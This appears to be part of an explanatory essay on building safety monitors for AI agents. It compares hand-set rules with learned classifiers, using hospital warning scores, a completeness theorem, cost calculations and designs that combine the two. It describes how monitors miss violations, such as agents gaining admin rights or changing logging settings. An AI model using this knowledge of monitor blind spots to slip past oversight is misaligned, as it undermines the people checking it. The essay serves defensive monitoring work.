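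A hand-set rule may still use signals from a trained model. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, fixed rules on tool names and file types describe 85% of the steps, and a language model judges the other 15%. If a team trains its detector for unauthorised access on verdicts from raters who excuse the finance department, the detector will report no unauthorised access there, and giving that signal a weight of 2 won't fix this. Simple detectors, on the other hand, can miss context. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that theirs detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first.

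A hand-set rule can also test well because it defines the outcomes it is tested against. Dhodapkar and Pishori's full monitor estimates how likely an agent is to reach the "violated" level within the next few steps. It caught 94.7% of violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs, but the same twelve rules decided which runs counted as violations. The 94.7% therefore measures how well the monitor predicts the rules' output, not how much harm the rules cover. The same limitation applies to the finding that only 3% to 4% of debugging and system administration runs ended in violation, because the rules don't count breaking a server as a violation.

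False alarms can make a rule useless even when its signals seem sensible. In a 2026 forum post, a developer described a detector that looked for agents trying to gain administrator rights, using signs such as writes to system folders and commands run with administrator powers. On a benchmark of agent runs, it flagged 33 of 44 harmful runs and 33 of 43 harmless ones, which is no better than chance. The developer then made it less sensitive and ran a retest, which had different starting figures. The share of harmful runs caught fell from 50.0% to 9.1%, while the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless runs flagged grew only from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

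The developer also compared 20 harmful and 20 harmless runs that the rule had flagged, using 12 measurements of the agent's behaviour. The best measurement was hardly better than guessing at telling them apart. Agents stuck on a difficult task and agents trying to break in both read system files and try commands that fail. The benchmark wasn't about administrator rights, so this is evidence against only one rule on one set of runs. But it does show that adjusting the weights can't help when the signals look the same in harmful and harmless runs, and training on those signals wouldn't have helped either.

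Hospitals have had this problem for years. *MEWS++* explains that designers of manual scores usually set thresholds to catch as many serious events as possible. Staff then get so many false alarms that they respond to all alarms more slowly.

Rules also need upkeep. If a company gives its agents a new way to change logging settings, the old detector may miss changes made that way. Someone has to be responsible for the list of tools and revise it whenever the agents change. A trained monitor needs updating as well, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that users of an opaque model may not understand how an update has changed its behaviour. A hand-set rule needs more frequent updates, but they are easier to check because users can compare the old and new versions line by line.

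Finally, the designers may be wrong. In 1928 the criminologist Ernest Burgess introduced a points score to predict whether prisoners would violate parole. It rated prisoners as higher risk for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Every weight had the sign Burgess intended, so a check for sign contradictions would have found none. Only evidence about what prisoners did could have shown whether these traits predicted violations, and even if they did, using them could still have been unfair. A monitor's designers therefore still need some thoroughly investigated runs to check their rule, even though they don't need labels to fit it.

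### Can a rulebook ever be complete?

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) presents a theorem that seems to rule out the whole approach. The theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether the program may run. The rulebook can be any finite length, but every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

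Suppose a program must never perform one forbidden action, such as opening a vault. Someone submits a program that runs another computation and opens the vault if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a rulebook that could certify every safe program could also confirm that every endless computation never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

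If a program opens the safe, a record of that step proves the violation, so a list of forbidden programs can in principle be complete. A list of permitted programs can't be, because no finite record of good behaviour proves that a program will never open the safe. Neither list can be complete for the requirement that a program's output must not depend on a secret, or for the requirement that it must eventually answer every request.

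For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, the proof also shows how to build a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would open the safe and so be unsafe, which means the rulebook can't certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe.

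A time limit makes all these questions answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right has to use about the whole limit on some programs. Any faster one must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

None of this favours a learned monitor. Pérez-Acle notes that a trained classifier is another fast checker, so it must also err or abstain on some programs. The theorem also doesn't give a probability of harm. The difficult programs are those that somebody designs to defeat the gatekeeper. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, 1.6% were unsafe, and tests that ran each program for 128 steps missed none of them.

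The theorem doesn't apply to the two-signal rule either, because that rule scores a finished run. Whether the agent changed its logging settings can be checked in the finite record of that run. The theorem matters to a team that wants to approve code before it runs.

Such a team can still guarantee that it allows every program it is obliged to allow and no forbidden one, if it has a checkable list that meets both conditions. The list may leave out other safe programs. Similarly, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple list that admitted only programs containing no forbidden action at all. It admitted 71.9% of all possible safe programs with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

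The paper also advises designers who want a guarantee before the program runs to use, where possible, criteria that a finite record can establish. Such a record can establish that a program "calls the audit hook before any write", but not that it never does anything harmful.

### Hand-set and learned scores in hospitals

Some hospital warning scores are simple hand-weighted sums and others are trained models, so they allow a large practical comparison. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 stays at seven hospital sites. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient died on an ordinary ward or moved from one to intensive care. The table leaves out NEWS2, whose AUROC was almost the same as the older NEWS's. The last two columns use the moderate-risk thresholds, which the researchers set to make the scores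 comparable with NEWS.

| Score | Kind | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Hand-weighted | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Hand-weighted | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

The best trained model clearly beat the hand-weighted scores. It caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS and flagged 41,540 fewer stays. But NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, caught 370 more deteriorations than the Epic index, the most widely available of these scores, and raised 6,170 fewer alerts. An earlier review of six studies, which *MultiCardioNet* summarises, found an average AUROC of 0.80 for fitted scores and 0.73 for hand-weighted ones. Staff had to examine 4.9 patients for each true case with the fitted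 scores and 7.1 with the hand-weighted ones.

On this evidence, a good learned monitor is worth having, but a team shouldn't assume that the one available to it is good. The label also depends on doctors' decisions to move patients to intensive care, so a score can do well partly by predicting those decisions. As with pneumonia, successful treatment can also hide how much danger a patient was in. Edelson and colleagues report that rapid-response nurses were receiving mobile alerts at four of the seven sites during the study.

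### Working out which monitor costs less

A team can compare monitors by how serious their mistakes are. In a hypothetical example, a test set contains 20 severe cases, 200 minor ones and many harmless runs.

| | Severe caught | Minor caught | False alarms | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 10 of 20 | 190 of 200 | 300 | 91% |
| Hand-set rule | 19 of 20 | 120 of 200 | 500 | 63% |

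On total recall and false alarms, the learned monitor looks far better. But it misses half of the severe cases, and the rule misses only one. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, missing a minor case costs 10 and missing a severe case costs *S*. Then

cost of the learned monitor = 10*S* + 10 × 10 + 300 = 10*S* + 400

cost of the rule = *S* + 80 × 10 + 500 = *S* + 1,300

The two are equal when 9*S* = 900, so the rule is cheaper once a severe miss costs more than 100.

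| Cost of a severe miss | Learned monitor | Hand-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1,310 |
| 50 | 900 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 10,400 | 2,300 |

A team that can't agree on an exact value for *S* may still agree on whether it's well above or well below 100. If missing a severe case lets someone steal the customer database, and missing a minor one wastes an hour of computing, few people would put the ratio as low as ten to one.

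The break-even point rises to 189 if a false alarm is weighted 5 instead of 1 because reviewers are scarce. It is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 severe cases. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall on those cases runs from about 27% to 73% for the learned monitor and from 75% to nearly 100% for the rule. If the rule's real advantage were five severe cases instead of nine, the break-even point would be 180.

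Doctors and statisticians use a similar calculation called net benefit, which Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, give as

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of cases. The threshold *p* expresses how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. They recommend this measure because AUROC ignores the threshold people use. But if the team put all the harmful cases in one class, the wrong monitor would score higher here. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, p/(1 − p) is 0.1, and the learned monitor scores (200 − 30)/N against (139 − 50)/N for the rule. The formula gives every true positive the same weight, so a team has to count severe cases separately or give them extra weight.

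Chi and Birbil also offer a method between the two options. It searches for small whole-number weights that maximise net benefit over a range of thresholds, and designers can forbid negative weights on chosen signals. The result looks like a hand-set rule, but its weights still depend on the labels.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for readable models and calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up readability. When data consist of meaningful named features, complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

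Rudin's other main argument is that explaining a black box afterwards is no substitute for using an interpretable model. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't tell which cases. Even an explanation that makes all the same predictions could use different features. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. When they deliberately damaged explanations, some established quality measures scored the damaged version higher.

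COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, requires more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In data from one Florida county, three if-then rules using only age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

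Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A company could adopt the weaker one for its safety monitors now, which would require fitting one extra model.

This argument supports readable models, whether they are set by hand or learned from data. An algorithm found the three rules for the Florida data, and most of the models Rudin recommends are also learned from data. Experts designed COMPAS, but it's a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin thinks people could understand the formula if the company published it. A readable model trained on bad labels will still have bad weights, but people can see them, as the pneumonia researchers saw the weight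 on asthma.

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. On the 24 real ones, a readable additive model had an average AUROC of 0.908, against 0.909 for the best black box. The paper's own more compact rule models trailed the leading methods by 0.6 to 1.4 points over all 40 datasets. A team can therefore use a model whose every curve it can inspect without losing much accuracy, though it may lose a little if it wants a rule short enough to remember.

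Readable models may take more work to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. No method was consistently best at classification, so a team has to try several. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that matching a black box takes considerable subject expertise. Rudin accepts this but considers the extra work small compared with the harm from a flawed model.

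A more basic difficulty for a safety monitor is that somebody must first turn the agent's transcript into named signals, and much of the information may be lost in the process. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for the final step, when the monitor combines the signals it already has.

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the priority on explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he observes that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing why they work. *"Just" accuracy?* summarises his argument as the view that accuracy established by testing matters most. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an explanation for its own sake, but it depends on testing against the right outcome. A drug trial compares patients' outcomes with and without the drug. An incident log offers no such comparison, and developers may discover the log's faults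 only by reading the monitor's weights. London's argument is much stronger once a team has a good audit set.

Showing people a model's workings doesn't always help them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights. Those who saw a model with just two visible weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when they should have. In the main experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

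The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. When they added a note pointing out the unusual features, the difference almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public using a model, so the result is little evidence of whether an engineer can spot a wrong sign, but it is more relevant to reviewers of flagged runs. Participants also corrected more errors in an experiment where they made their own estimate first, so reviewers should probably read a run before they see the monitor's score.

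*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. That may be true in everyday use, but when someone needs to know whether a monitor treats a warning sign as reassuring, an approximation could be wrong about that sign.

### Choosing a rule, a learned monitor or both

A hand-set rule is better when labels are scarce or known to be misleading, the designers agree on whether each signal should raise or lower the score, and programs can detect the signals reliably. It is especially suitable when missing a severe case is much worse than any other error. A learned monitor is better when investigators have established the true outcome for many cases, including severe ones, or when the danger lies in a conversation's wording and can't be captured by a short list of signals.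 The learned monitor should still pass the tests for sign and order contradictions. If only a few weights fail and the labels are otherwise sound, constraining those weights is less work than starting again.

Many teams will want both, and the safest way to combine them is to use the rule as a floor:

final score = max(learned score, minimum set by the rule)

The rule can raise the learned monitor's score but never lower it, and the monitor can't override the minimum the rule sets. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, applies this to content moderation. A language model classifies each message as safe, for review or to be blocked. Fixed rules then check for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and they can only change a verdict to "block". The system stores the model's original reasoning with the override so an auditor can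 see where they differed. In the recipe's example, the model passes a friendly product review, but the rule blocks it because it contains an email address. Whether that block is correct or a false alarm depends on the policy.

In the earlier example, the designers could set a minimum of 30% for unauthorised data access and 60% for data access combined with a logging change. This would raise run A from 5.7% to 60% and run B from 18.2% to 30%. But the learned monitor itself would be unchanged. A run with only a logging change would still get 0.8%, below the 1.8% for a run with no warning signs, because no minimum covers it. Designers need a minimum for every signal that matters by itself.

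The floor also adds false alarms. In the invented cost comparison, flagging every run that either monitor flags would catch at least 19 severe cases and 190 minor ones, with at most 800 false alarms. The total cost would be at most *S* + 900, which is lower than the rule's *S* + 1,300 however much the two monitors' flags overlap. It is also lower than the learned monitor's cost if *S*, the cost of a severe miss, is above 56. But reviewers might have to read up to 1,020 runs, compared with 639 for the rule and 500 for the learned monitor. If they can't, the team could limit the rule to signs of severe harm and measure the result again.

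Sending reviewers only the cases that both monitors flag would cut the workload, but it would drop every case the learned monitor doesn't flag, so at most 10 of the 20 severe cases would reach reviewers.

| Combination | Where it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets a minimum for the learned score | Designers can name the severe harms, but many milder ones are hard to describe | More false alarms, and two systems to maintain |
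| Rule sorts runs into levels, learned score orders them within a level | Reviewers can't read every flagged run | A false alarm at a high level goes ahead of every real case below it |
| Rule decides clear cases, learned monitor decides the rest | Many cases are simple, and people affected deserve a reason | The hard cases stay opaque |
| Trained detectors find the signals, people set the weights | Signals are hard to detect with fixed code | Each detector needs its own labels and tests |

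*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested the third combination on decisions about 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors. Readable rules handled the cases they could certify and passed the rest to XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. The rules did nearly as well as XGBoost would have on decisions supported by two certifications, and most of the extra error came from decisions with only one. XGBoost was right on 70.4% of the kidneys passed to it, so those cases were difficult for it too. Unlike a floor, this design lets the rules clear a run, which then never reaches the learned monitor. A safety team that copies the design should therefore let the rules clear runs only with great care.

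Using both monitors also lets a reviewer investigate each run where the rule raises a low learned score and find out whether the learned monitor or the rule is wrong.
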